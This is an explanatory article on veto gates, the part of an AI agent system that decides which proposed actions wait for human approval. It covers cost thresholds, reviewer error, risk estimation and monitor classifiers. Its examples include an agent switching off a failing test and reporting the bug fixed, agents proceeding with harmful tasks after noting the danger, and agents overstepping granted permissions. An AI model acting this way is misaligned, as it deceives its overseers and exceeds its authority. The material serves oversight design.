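# Learning when an AI system should ask for a human veto

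## What a veto gate is and which parts can be learned

A veto gate is the part of an AI system that decides whether each action the system proposes runs at once or waits for a person who can stop it. Veto gates are used with AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to edit files, send messages, move money and change records. A person cannot review everything a busy agent does, so an engineer usually writes a rule or sets a threshold to determine which actions a person sees. The gate can instead learn this from data, such as records of which past actions turned out wrong and which ones people stopped.

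A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in how a program reads dates, and the agent proposes ten actions. The last column gives the estimated probability that each action is wrong or harmful. These figures are invented for illustration.

| | Proposed action | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the failing test | 0.001 |
| 2 | Search for every use of the date function | 0.001 |
| 3 | Rewrite the function | 0.20 |
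| 4 | Run the test suite | 0.005 |
| 5 | Install a date-handling package from a public registry | 0.06 |
| 6 | Delete a folder of cached build files | 0.02 |
| 7 | Switch off a slow test that still fails | 0.30 |
| 8 | Save the changes to the agent's own branch | 0.01 |
| 9 | Convert the date column in the live customer database | 0.08 |
| 10 | Tell the team that the bug is gone | 0.05 |

If the gate stops at all ten actions, the developer has to answer questions even about reading files, but with no stops at all, changes to the customer database run without review. If the gate stops when the estimate exceeds 0.10, the developer sees actions 3 and 7 and the other eight run. Those eight include the database conversion, the only action on the list that could damage records in a way that is hard to repair.

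### One action, from proposal to record

In action 7, the agent proposes to switch off the test. The gate, which sits in the software that executes the agent's commands, holds the command back and computes a risk estimate *h*, its probability that the action is wrong or harmful. The gate asks when *h* is above a threshold *t*, which means it pauses the action and shows it to the reviewer, the human who can veto it. Here *h* is 0.30 and *t* is 0.10, so the gate asks the developer, who notices that the slow test fails because of the bug the agent is supposed to fix, and vetoes the change. The gate then records the situation, the proposal, the estimate and the answer, and most of what a gate can learn comes from such records.

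The veto policy is the whole rule that maps a situation and a proposed action to one of three results (run, ask, or block without asking). Its simplest form is a single threshold, *t*, on the chance that the action is wrong. Some researchers instead score the chance that the action is right, so their cut-off corresponds to 1 − *t*.

Five more quantities determine whether a given question was worth putting to the reviewer. The right-hand column applies them to the database conversion.

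| Quantity | Meaning | For action 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking cost, *c* | The reviewer's time, interruption and delay for one ask | Five minutes of the developer's attention |
| Harm cost, *L* | The loss when a wrong action runs | Corrupted customer records |
| Catch rate, *s* | The probability that the reviewer vetoes an action that is in fact wrong | How often the developer spots a faulty conversion |
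| False veto rate, *f* | The probability that the reviewer stops an action that is in fact right | How often the developer refuses a sound one |
| Lost benefit, *B* | What a false veto throws away | The bug stays in place for another day |

Asking is worthwhile when the harm it is expected to prevent outweighs the reviewer's time and the good actions lost to false vetoes. The gate's coverage is the share of actions it lets run without asking, eight in ten in the example. Its calibration is how closely its estimates match how often actions turn out wrong. If the gate is well calibrated, about 30 in every 100 actions that it scores at 0.30 turn out wrong.

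### Waiting for approval, or acting unless someone objects

A gate can also announce an action and let it run unless the reviewer stops it within a set time, rather than waiting for an answer. This timed veto goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), an MIT technical report on the remote control of underwater vehicles. The report set out ten levels of automation, from a human who does everything to a computer that ignores the human. In the condensed list reproduced in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), a computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and a computer at level 6 allows a restricted time for a veto before it acts. The 1978 wording for level 6 was more generous, with the computer informing the human "in plenty of time to stop it".

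The two levels are adjacent on the list, but they differ in what happens when the reviewer does not respond. Under approval the action waits, which causes delay, whereas under a timed veto it runs. The catch rate under a timed veto therefore depends on whether the reviewer looks in time as well as on whether they recognise a mistake. If a developer would spot 90% of faulty conversions but looks in time only 60% of the time, the catch rate is 54%, assuming the two are independent. Silence is also poor evidence to learn from, because the reviewer may have been content with the action or may not have seen it. Johnson and colleagues note a related gap in the original scheme. Level 6 implies that the human monitors the computer as it works and has some means of stopping it, but the scheme's breakdown of human and computer functions includes no stop function.

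The levels give little help in choosing between the two arrangements. According to a later book chapter on O'Reilly, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and never intended the list as design guidance. Johnson and colleagues point out that the original table also covered only "a single elemental decisive step". That describes one command from a coding agent reasonably well but fits an afternoon's work poorly, because ten individually harmless steps can add up to a bad result.

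### Stopping a proposal and supplying the answer

A veto is a human's decision to stop something the machine has proposed. It differs from a deferral, in which the machine hands the case to a human to answer. Learning to defer means training a system to hand over cases where it expects a human to do better.

Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, draw this line with an example from content moderation. Under human oversight, a moderator sees a message together with the machine's verdict on it, and accepts or rejects the verdict. Under what the survey terms learning to abstain, a separate component assigns each message either to the machine or to the moderator, and whichever one gets it decides alone. (Their overseer may also replace a rejected verdict with one of their own, so their notion of oversight is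 a little wider than a bare veto.)

Much of the evidence on learned policies concerns deferral. Punzi and colleagues selected 53 papers on learning to defer and 37 on learning to reject, in which the machine learns when to withhold an answer. These counts depend on which papers they chose to include, so they are only a rough guide to the size of each field. They also looked at studies of the effects of human oversight but did not attempt a formal survey.

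Results from deferral research about predicting the machine's errors carry over well to vetoes, because both designs need those predictions. The results about people carry over less well, because deferral research measures how accurately a person performs the task, whereas a veto depends on whether a person notices the flaw in a finished proposal. A developer who could write a correct database conversion in an hour may well miss the error in someone else's after looking at it for twenty seconds. Also, a deferred case ends with an answer, while a vetoed action leaves the work undone until the agent or the developer tries something else.

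### Rules that people set by hand

The most common hand-made policy sorts actions into tiers by type. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that worked in a web browser, asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk operations. In the coding example, a tiered rule might let the agent read and search freely but require it to ask before it deletes anything or touches a live database. Under that rule, the agent would ask before action 9. It would also ask before deleting cached build files that nobody needs, and it could switch off the failing test without asking.

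The other common form is a numerical cut-off. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for tool-using agents based on whether an action can be undone. For each tool that changes records, a human curator specifies in advance how its effects could be reversed. An exact inverse can score up to 1. A compensating step that leaves some loss, such as a cancellation fee, scores less. An effect that escapes the system scores 0. When the agent proposes a call, the software searches for a sequence of steps that would undo it and gives the sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step. It refuses the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

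POLAR differs from the gate in the coding example in two ways. First, its score measures how reversible an action is, not how likely it is to be wrong. An agent can book the wrong flight but easily undo the booking, or send an irreversible refund that the customer wanted. Second, the version that Kang and colleagues evaluated blocks actions automatically instead of asking a person. They also built a mode that asks the user to confirm, but withheld its comparative results because their archived records conflicted. Their experiments are therefore evidence about a hand-set cut-off, not about human vetoes.

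The same cut-off can have very different effects in different domains. Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In 996 logged decisions where the gate had at least one candidate to score, some candidate cleared the 0.80 cut-off in 100% of the retail decisions, 98.7% of the telecom decisions and 36.6% of the airline decisions. Raising the cut-off to 0.85 would change nothing in retail or telecom but would cut the airline figure to 17.6%. Raising it to 0.90 would cut the retail figure to 48.9%. Nobody had calibrated the cut-off against harm in any of the three domains.

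The effect on the tasks was just as uneven, with average reward rising in eight of eighteen combinations of model and domain. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on airline tasks, where rewards run from 0 to 1. On retail tasks, the reward of one of the stronger models, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. For that model, POLAR most often blocked the call to return a delivered order, which is a common and legitimate customer request. The airline gains are also hard to attribute to the scoring. In one test, Kang and colleagues removed most of the curator's relations, which left a gate close to a blanket refusal, and its gain (0.087) was no smaller than that of the full version (0.080). Task reward does not measure prevented harm, so the experiments cannot show whether POLAR prevented any.

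A fixed threshold also ignores the consequences of a mistake. In the coding example, a threshold of 0.10 flags the rewritten function, which is fairly likely to be wrong but which the developer can undo in seconds. It lets through the database conversion, which is less likely to be wrong but would do far more damage if it were. Lowering the threshold to 0.07 flags the conversion too, but the gate still flags the function. A fixed threshold also doesn't adjust to drift, meaning change over time in the proposed actions, the system itself or the reviewer's standards. If the team switches to a new model that makes half as many mistakes, or mistakes of a new kind, the threshold stays the same.

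Fixed rules still have a good case because anyone can read "ask before touching the live database", predict what the rule will do, and check afterwards whether the gate obeyed it. Each of POLAR's refusals can likewise be traced to a particular entry that the curator wrote, although Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the entry itself may be mistaken. Fixed rules also need no data. A team may have no examples of its agent destroying a customer database, so a learned estimate would have almost nothing to go on for the action that matters most, while a written rule works from the first day. For a short list of disastrous actions, the written rule seems the better choice even where plenty of data exists on everything else. Learning has most to offer for the large set of frequent actions with moderate stakes.

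### What can be learned

Three parts of a gate can be learned from data, or a system can learn the whole veto policy at once. The first part is the risk estimate. A model can be trained on past actions, each labeled right or wrong, to predict *h* for a new one. The second is the threshold. An engineer can keep an existing estimate, even a crude one, and use reviewed cases to find the value of *t* that keeps errors among unreviewed actions to a tolerable rate. The third is a model of the reviewer, which estimates *s* and *f*, ideally for each kind of action, since a developer may review database work more carefully than package installs. A system that learns the whole policy maps the situation and proposed action directly to run, ask or block. All four approaches need more data than a hand-set rule. Learning the whole policy also gives up most of the legibility that makes a hand-set rule attractive,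 because it leaves no separate estimate or threshold to inspect.

In 2026, an international group of researchers, AI developers and government bodies advised those who build agents to use data on demonstrated performance to decide when to relax approval requirements, instead of fixing the level of autonomy in advance. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. If an agent completes a hundred database conversions without a fault, its true error rate could still be nearly 3%, at 95% confidence. That rate may be acceptable for cached files but is alarming for customer records. Each time approval requirements are relaxed, the reviewer also sees fewer actions, which leaves less evidence for the next adjustment.

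## When asking is worth its cost

A few lines of algebra give the threshold at which the benefits of asking outweigh its drawbacks, and learned gates are meant to approximate that threshold.

The simplest case has a perfect reviewer, who vetoes every wrong action and approves every right one. If the gate runs an action, the average loss is *hL*, the probability of a mistake times the harm it does. If the gate asks, the loss is *c*, however the action would have turned out. Asking is cheaper when *hL* is greater than *c*, so the threshold is

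*t* = *c* / *L*

Suppose an ask takes $2 of the developer's time and a bad package install takes $500 to clean up. The risk threshold for asking is then 2/500, or 0.4%. The install in the coding example had an estimated risk of 6%, so running it without asking costs $30 on average and the gate should ask.

The threshold depends on *L*, so it differs from action to action. A faulty rewrite of the date function might cost $5 to undo, which gives a threshold of 40%. The rewrite's estimated risk is 20%, so the gate lets it run. A botched conversion of the customer database might cost $50,000, which gives a threshold of 0.004%. The conversion's estimated risk is 8%, so the gate sends it to a human. A single cut-off of 10% got both wrong, because it sent the rewrite to a human and let the conversion run.

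The threshold also shows how many approvals to expect. Actions at the 0.4% threshold are wrong once in 250 times, and reviewing 250 of them costs $500, the same as the one mistake the reviews prevent. At these prices, the requests aren't too frequent even if a developer approves 249 of the 250, though the developer may well conclude that they are.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves this result for a language model that either acts on its own decision or escalates it to a human. The cut-off is expressed as the probability that the model is right, and equals 1 − *c*/*L*, or 99.6% at the prices above. Like the derivation above, the proof compares the two costs for a single decision. The paper calls the cut-off unique, which is strictly true only if some decisions fall close to it. If no action has a risk between 0.3% and 0.5%, every threshold in that gap performs equally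 well.

The theorem assumes calibrated probabilities, and a companion theorem shows that the expected loss rises with the size of any constant bias. Even a small bias matters when mistakes are serious. If a model's estimate of its chance of being right is two percentage points too high, it escalates only when the true risk exceeds 2.4%, six times the proper threshold, and if the estimate is two points too low, it escalates everything. The theorem also treats the human as infallible, because the correct answer in this set-up is whatever the human prefers.

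### Chow's reject option

C. K. Chow derived the rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, and Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) worked out its consequences. The machine rejects a character, passing it on for a second scan or a manual inspection, when the probability of the most likely reading falls below 1 − *t*. Here *t* is the extra penalty for a rejection over a correct reading, divided by the extra penalty for an error over a correct reading. If correct readings carry no penalty, *t* is again *c*/*L*.

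The same ratio is implicit in *The Stochastic Gap* (2026), a paper on agents. It assigns one cost to an automated decision, a higher cost to a decision escalated to a human, and a penalty to each automated error. To minimize the expected total for a single decision, the system should escalate when the probability of an automated error exceeds the difference between the two costs divided by the penalty.

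Chow also found a way to calculate the error rate without checking any answers. If a builder lowers the threshold slightly, the extra cases that the machine rejects each have a risk of about *t*, so multiplying their number by *t* gives roughly how many errors they contain. Adding these up from a threshold of zero to the current one gives the error rate for everything the machine accepts. A builder could audit a veto gate this way with little work, by counting how many actions the gate would ask about at each threshold. But the calculation adds up the gate's own risk estimates, so if those are too low, the calculated error rate will be too low as well.

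Chow's rule also depends on good probability estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of image classification in remote sensing, shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. It reports better results from a separate threshold for each class of image.

### A reviewer who makes mistakes

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) criticizes the usual approval gate for being designed as if a human were always available and reliable. The formula below drops the assumption of reliability, because real reviewers miss things. It follows from the definitions of the catch rate *s*, the false veto rate *f* and the lost benefit *B*, not from a published paper, and its figures are illustrative.

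Running the action still costs *hL* on average. Asking now has three costs. The gate always pays *c*. If the action is wrong, the reviewer misses the mistake with probability 1 − *s*, which adds *h*(1 − *s*)*L*. If the action is right, the reviewer stops it anyway with probability *f*, which adds (1 − *h*)*fB*. Asking is cheaper when

*hL* > *c* + *h*(1 − *s*)*L* + (1 − *h*)*fB*

and collecting the terms in *h* gives

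*h* > (*c* + *fB*) / (*sL* + *fB*)

With a perfect reviewer, *s* is 1 and *f* is 0, so the formula becomes *c*/*L* again. If *c* stays at $2 and *L* at $500, but the developer catches only 80% of wrong actions and refuses 5% of right ones, and each mistaken refusal loses $20, the threshold rises from 0.40% to 3/401, or about 0.75%.

| Risk | Average cost of running | Asking a perfect reviewer | Asking this developer |
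|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $1.00 | $2.00 | $3.20 |
| 0.5% | $2.50 | $2.00 | $3.50 |
| 1% | $5.00 | $2.00 | $3.99 |
| 5% | $25.00 | $2.00 | $7.95 |

At a risk of 0.5%, a perfect reviewer would be worth asking, but this developer isn't. False vetoes alone would raise the threshold for asking to 0.60%, while missed mistakes alone would raise it to 0.50%. The developer seldom vetoes a correct action, but nearly all actions near the threshold are correct, so false vetoes add almost $1 to the average cost of asking.

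The formula has an awkward consequence, which is that a worse reviewer gets fewer questions. If the catch rate drops to 20%, the threshold climbs to about 3%, and more risky actions run without review. But the gate can also block an action without asking. A block costs *B* whenever the action was right, or (1 − *h*)*B* on average. At the original figures, blocking becomes cheaper than asking at a risk of about 14%, whereas with a perfect reviewer it does so only at 90%. Reviewer error therefore narrows the range in which asking makes sense from both ends. With a catch rate of 20% the range runs only from about 3% to 4%, and with a catch rate of 10% it disappears, leaving the gate to run everything below about 4% and block the rest. (All this treats *s* as fixed, although it may fall as the number of asks grows.)

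*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described the same choice between acting, asking and doing nothing. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to open the calendar or draft an appointment. A text classifier estimated the probability that the user wanted this. LookOut then chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

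The expected utility of each option is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the action is wanted. The lines for doing nothing and asking cross at one probability, and the lines for asking and acting cross at a higher one. LookOut did nothing below the lower crossing, asked between the two, and acted above the higher one. In a veto gate, the probability that the action is wanted corresponds to 1 − *h*, and doing nothing means blocking the action.

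The values in Horvitz's scheme also change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window bothers a user more when they are concentrating on something else, so LookOut would need a higher probability before acting. The burden of answering a question varies too, since one that takes a developer ten seconds at their desk may take half an hour at three in the morning. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule that allows for this by setting a separate rejection cost for each case.

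### Where the costs come from

The obvious way to get *c*, *L* and *B* is to ask the people responsible. LookOut had default utilities, but its users could enter their own. This works reasonably well for a bad package install, because the review and the clean-up both take engineers' time. It works less well if the mistake would expose customers' addresses, because somebody has to decide how many minutes of a developer's attention a customer's privacy is worth. Franc, Prusa and Voracek, in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), point out that a rejection cost is hard to state when it has different units from the cost of an error.

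Another way is to infer the costs from people's past choices. LookOut's users could set the two thresholds directly instead of specifying utilities, but Horvitz notes that a threshold chosen this way still implies a set of utilities. In the coding example, if an ask costs $2 and the reviewer is perfect, the threshold of 0.10 implies that a mistake costs $20, whether the agent has rewritten a function or damaged the customer database. Few teams would knowingly agree to that figure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju similarly infer language models' thresholds from their behavior, by estimating the accuracy at which each model escalates half the time.

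But past choices reflect beliefs as well as values, and the record doesn't separate the two. A developer who never checks package installs may consider a bad package a minor nuisance, or may not know that public registries sometimes carry malicious ones. If the developer doesn't know, a gate that attributes the habit to values would set *L* too low and preserve the mistake. Choices also reflect the interests of whoever makes them. The developer spends the time on reviews, while customers suffer most of the harm from a corrupted database, so estimates of harm inferred from the developer's approvals include the customers' losses only as far as the developer cares about them.

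A team can also limit the number of asks instead of setting a penalty for each one. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends this when nobody can set a precise penalty for abstaining and the bottleneck is how fast people can process the cases. It credits Chow's 1957 paper with deriving the best rule for this version too. Franc and colleagues compare three ways to state the problem. A builder can set a penalty for each abstention, cap the average loss among the cases the system decides itself, or fix a minimum share of cases it must decide. They prove that all three lead to the same kind of policy, in which the system abstains when the expected loss is above a threshold and sometimes chooses at random when it is exactly at the threshold.

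The budget still implies a price for each question. Suppose an agent proposes 2,000 actions a day and the developer will answer twenty questions. The gate ranks the actions by expected harm, *hL*, and asks about the top twenty. If the twentieth has an expected harm of $6, the team is acting as if a question cost about $6, three times the value of the developer's time. The team may have good reasons, such as protecting the developer's concentration, but it has still judged how much harm to accept in return. The ranking also needs at least relative values for *L*, or the gate will use up the budget on likely but trivial mistakes.

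Learning doesn't remove the need for this judgement. Data can show how often actions go wrong, how often the reviewer notices, how long a review takes and, with enough incident records, what past mistakes cost to repair. But it can't determine how many interruptions are worth accepting to spare one customer a leaked address. Even a system that learns the whole veto policy needs a loss function, and whoever writes that function decides the tradeoff, perhaps without noticing.

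### When the harm cost is wrong by a factor of ten

Estimates of *L* are often rough, and the threshold is almost inversely proportional to the estimate used. The table shows how many of the coding agent's ten actions would exceed the threshold if they all had the same harm cost, with the other figures unchanged from the fallible-reviewer example.

| Harm cost | Threshold | Actions above it |
|---|---|---|
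| $50 | 7.3% | 3 of 10 |
| $500 | 0.75% | 7 of 10 |
| $5,000 | 0.075% | 10 of 10 |

Setting *L* too low can cost much more than setting it too high. Suppose the team sets *L* at $500 when the true figure is $5,000. The gate runs an action with a 0.5% risk at an average cost of $25, when asking would have cost about $8. If the true figure is instead $50, the gate asks about an action with a 2% risk at a cost of about $3.20, when running it would have cost $1. At these prices, an unnecessary ask wastes at most about $3, but the loss from failing to ask when needed grows with the true *L*.

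A team that is unsure of *L* should therefore lean toward a high estimate. The cost comparison is linear in *L*, so the team should use the average of the possible values, as long as *L* is unrelated to the other quantities. If $50, $500 and $5,000 seem equally likely, the average is $1,850 and the threshold is about 0.2%. This argument is weaker when an agent proposes very large numbers of low-risk actions, because thousands of unnecessary asks at $3 each can cost more than the mistakes they prevent.

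Teams may also underestimate *L* by counting only the immediate damage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a model in which errors spread through later actions that nobody reviews. If an agent's average harm per action is a third of the cost of a review, the best policy in the model is to review nothing when errors don't spread. When they do spread, the best policy at the book's chosen settings is to review about a fifth of the actions. The book offers this as a conceptual model, not an estimate, so the exact share means little. The direction of the effect seems right, however, because a wrong date format does more harm once the agent has copied it into six reports.

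### Harms that nobody can undo

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises those who deploy agents to match human intervention to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action. A gate can do this by using a higher *L* for irreversible actions in the same formula. Alternatively, it can apply a hard rule that certain actions always go to a human, or never run, whatever the risk estimate.

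The shortage of data on disasters already favors written rules, and it becomes decisive when the harm is very large. If a mistake would cost $5 million and the other figures stay the same, the threshold is less than one in a million. A team would need about four million fault-free runs to show with 95% confidence that an action's error rate is that low. The expected-cost rule then amounts to "always ask", and writing that down as a rule is simpler and safer.

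A more basic objection to averaging is that the formula treats one loss of $5 million as equal to ten thousand losses of $500, but a company that could absorb the small losses over several years may not survive the large one. An action with a one in 10,000 chance of ruining the company has a 63% chance of doing so if it is repeated 10,000 times. In principle, *L* should include the value of staying in business, but people who fill in a cost table rarely consider this.

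One argument against hard rules is that irreversible actions are common. Nobody can recall an email once it has been read, yet an office agent may send two hundred a day, nearly all of them harmless. If a rule sends each one to a human and each review costs $2, the rule costs $400 a day and trains the reviewer to click "approve" out of habit. Hard rules also cover only the cases people foresaw when writing them. For example, a rule against deleting databases doesn't cover an agent that overwrites every row with blanks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list all of an agent's possible action sequences and failures in advance, because developers build agents to be flexible.

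"Always ask" may also be too weak a rule for the worst cases. If a developer catches 80% of mistakes and each missed one costs $5 million, blocking the action is cheaper than asking whenever the risk of a mistake is above about one in 59,000. This assumes a right action is worth $20. A more valuable action would justify more risk, but one tired person's approval is still poor protection against a harm this large.

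Hard rules are therefore best kept for actions that are both irreversible and severe. Even for those actions, the most useful rule may require the agent to take a precaution instead of asking. If the agent must make and test a backup before it converts the customer database, a faulty conversion might cost $50 to reverse instead of $50,000. The threshold for asking then rises to about 7%, and the conversion, at an estimated 8%, becomes borderline.

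## Estimating how likely an action is to be wrong

With a tested backup, the database conversion is a borderline case, so a small error in its estimated risk is enough to change whether a person sees it. A real gate has to compute that estimate, and its builder must first decide which event's probability to estimate.

### Wrong actions and vetoed actions

A builder can train the gate to predict either that an action is wrong or that the reviewer would veto it. Vetoes are easier to collect because every request gets an answer, while an error such as a corrupted record may go unnoticed for months. But the cost formula uses the probability that the action is wrong, which can differ greatly from the probability of a veto.

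The probability of a veto, *v*, follows from the catch rate and the false veto rate:

*v* = *hs* + (1 − *h*)*f*

If the developer catches 80% of wrong actions (*s*) and refuses 5% of right ones (*f*), whatever the action, they would veto the package install, which has a 6% risk of being wrong, 9.5% of the time. They would veto reading a file, which has a 0.1% risk, 5.1% of the time. A sixtyfold difference in risk therefore produces less than a twofold difference in veto rate. The gate can recover the risk *h* from the predicted veto rate *v* by computing *h* = (*v* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*), but only if it has good values for *s* and *f*. If the developer can't recognize a certain kind of flaw at all, *s* equals *f* for that kind, and predicted vetoes carry no information about it.

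Reviewers can overlook even obvious danger. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code, hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while a classifier designed to detect harm blocked 89% of the same commands. A gate that copied the testers' answers perfectly would have let 86% of the commands run. These are a company's figures about its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own code. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the testers or the classifier would stop a harmless one. These limitations seem unlikely to explain a gap of 75 points.

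Accuracy is also a misleading score for a gate that predicts vetoes. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a gate that always predicts approval is 97% accurate even though it never asks the user.

The reviewer's answer is a better target when the question is what the user is willing to allow. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that an action's harm depends on the authority the user granted, which the text of the action doesn't contain. One person is happy for an agent to read their location and another would rather type in the city, and neither is mistaken. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to decide what data a fictional assistant could share, then predicted each person's decisions from their earlier answers and those of similar people. The predictions were right 85.1% of the time,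 and 66.9% of the time for people with no earlier answers. In *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, Cui, Ding and Bi (2026) add a constraint that prevents the model from predicting that a user will refuse a broad permission but approve a narrower one within it. People's answers are still an imperfect guide to what they want, because Wu and colleagues found that participants often granted too much or too little.

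Recorded outcomes also have gaps. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) studied a child-abuse hotline where workers decide which calls to investigate. The hotline's existing model predicted whether a child would end up in foster care, but some children at serious risk never do. The workers' decisions reflected this risk even when the outcome labels didn't. Outcomes are also missing for calls that workers screen out, just as nobody finds out whether a vetoed action would have failed. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore train on the experts' decisions where the experts appear to agree consistently, and on outcomes elsewhere. The method assumes that experts who agree are correct, but the researchers point out that experts can also agree because they share a bias, which can't be detected from the data alone.

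For most agent actions, a builder should train on whether the action went wrong and treat vetoes as noisy evidence of the outcome. When the question is whether the user permits an action, the user's answer comes close to defining whether it is wrong. In both cases, predicting vetoes also helps the system avoid requests that the reviewer is certain to approve, which take time and change nothing.

### Where the estimate can come from

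The easiest way to estimate how likely an action is to be wrong is to ask the agent how confident it is. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 software tasks, then asked a second agent built on the same model how likely each finished patch was to be correct. The average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which succeeded on 35% of tasks; 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, which succeeded on 22%; and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded on 27%.

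The answers were also poor at distinguishing good patches from bad ones. The three models had AUROCs of 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Prompting the models to look for bugs instead of checking correctness reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a plausible one-line fix that later failed an 85% chance of success, while the bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after finding that later code would drop the new field.

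An agent may judge a risk correctly and still not act on that judgement. In *SEAM* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, agents that could reason before answering said to stop on 90–97% of harmful tasks when asked separately. During the tasks themselves they often went ahead, in some runs after writing down the problem, such as that the patient they were booking for an MRI had a pacemaker. This is a good reason for the gate to request the risk estimate in a separate step and act on it in software. But the agents also said to stop on 9–15% of matching harmless tasks. At rates like these, if one action in a hundred is harmful, only about 7% of the stops would be for harmful actions.

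A gate can instead sample the agent's answer several times and treat disagreement as a sign of risk. This fails when the agent makes the same mistake every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew fifteen samples per question and separated the errors the model repeated every time from those that varied. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a standard measure of disagreement had an AUROC of 0.88 on the varying errors and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, on the repeated ones. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones.

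Reasoning seems to make the problem worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compares the same Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance rose from 0.30 to 0.49. The models also made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so majority voting didn't clearly do worse, but agreement is less useful for catching the mistakes that remain. Both studies used questions with known answers, but the same problem would arise if an agent proposed switching off a failing test in all ten of its samples.

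Another option is a separate classifier, trained on past cases labeled right or wrong. Tan and colleagues trained small classifiers on the model's internal activations, which reached an AUROC of 0.79 on the repeated errors described above. That fell to 0.73 when the classifier had been trained on a different set of questions, so a classifier trained on code edits may do worse on database work. Adding the activations of a second model, from a different family, raised the two figures to 0.87 and 0.83, probably because different models seldom make the same mistakes. A classifier for agent actions needs both the user's request and the command as input.

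A builder without labels can prompt a second model to judge the risk. The action guard in *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for supervised web agents, asks a model whether an action is irreversible or potentially harmful and tells it to require approval when unsure. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a similar design. Its model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to allow an action. The model blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

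In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misread a vague remark as consent. For example, it took "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history. Both designs also return yes or no instead of a probability, with the cut-off implicit in the prompt's wording, so a builder can't compare the result with a threshold based on how bad each kind of error would be.

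### How eight models decide when to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who proved the threshold theorem, also measured what language models do when nobody gives them a threshold. They tested eight models, two from each of four families, on records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest kept a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd-workers labeled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user rated higher. In the loan task, a prediction was correct if it matched the lender's decision, whether or not the borrower repaid.

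Each test has two turns. In the first, the model reads the case and usually a signal, a sentence about how accurate a simple statistical rule is for similar cases. For example, the signal might be that the lender approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The model then makes its prediction. In the second turn, it sees that prediction and decides whether to act on it or escalate to a human.

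Because the accuracy stated in the signal varies, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju could plot each model's escalation rate against that accuracy. They fitted a straight line to the points. The accuracy at which the line crosses 50% is the model's implicit threshold, above which it usually acts. They then removed the signal and compared the new escalation rate with the plot. If a model escalates 30% of cases without a signal, and its plot shows 30% escalation at an accuracy of 88%, its implied estimate of its own accuracy is 88%.

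The implicit thresholds ran from 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A value above 100% means the fitted line never drops to the halfway mark, so the model escalates most cases no matter how accurate the signal is. Under the cost formula, GPT-5-mini behaves as if a mistake were about twice as bad as an ask, and GPT-5-nano, with a threshold of 91%, as if it were eleven times as bad.

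Model size didn't predict the threshold. The larger GPT-5 model's threshold was 38 points lower than the smaller one's, while the larger Qwen3.5 model's was 25 points higher. Size also didn't predict the self-estimates, which were too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its average accuracy of 78%, but its self-estimate was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one toxic-comment condition. Individual self-estimates are rough because several curves rise and fall, so one escalation rate can match more than one accuracy.

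DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next tried to correct the decisions. They treated a mistake as four times as bad as an escalation, so the right policy is to escalate when accuracy is below 75%. The table shows the share of decisions that followed this policy.

| Accuracy signal, plus | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
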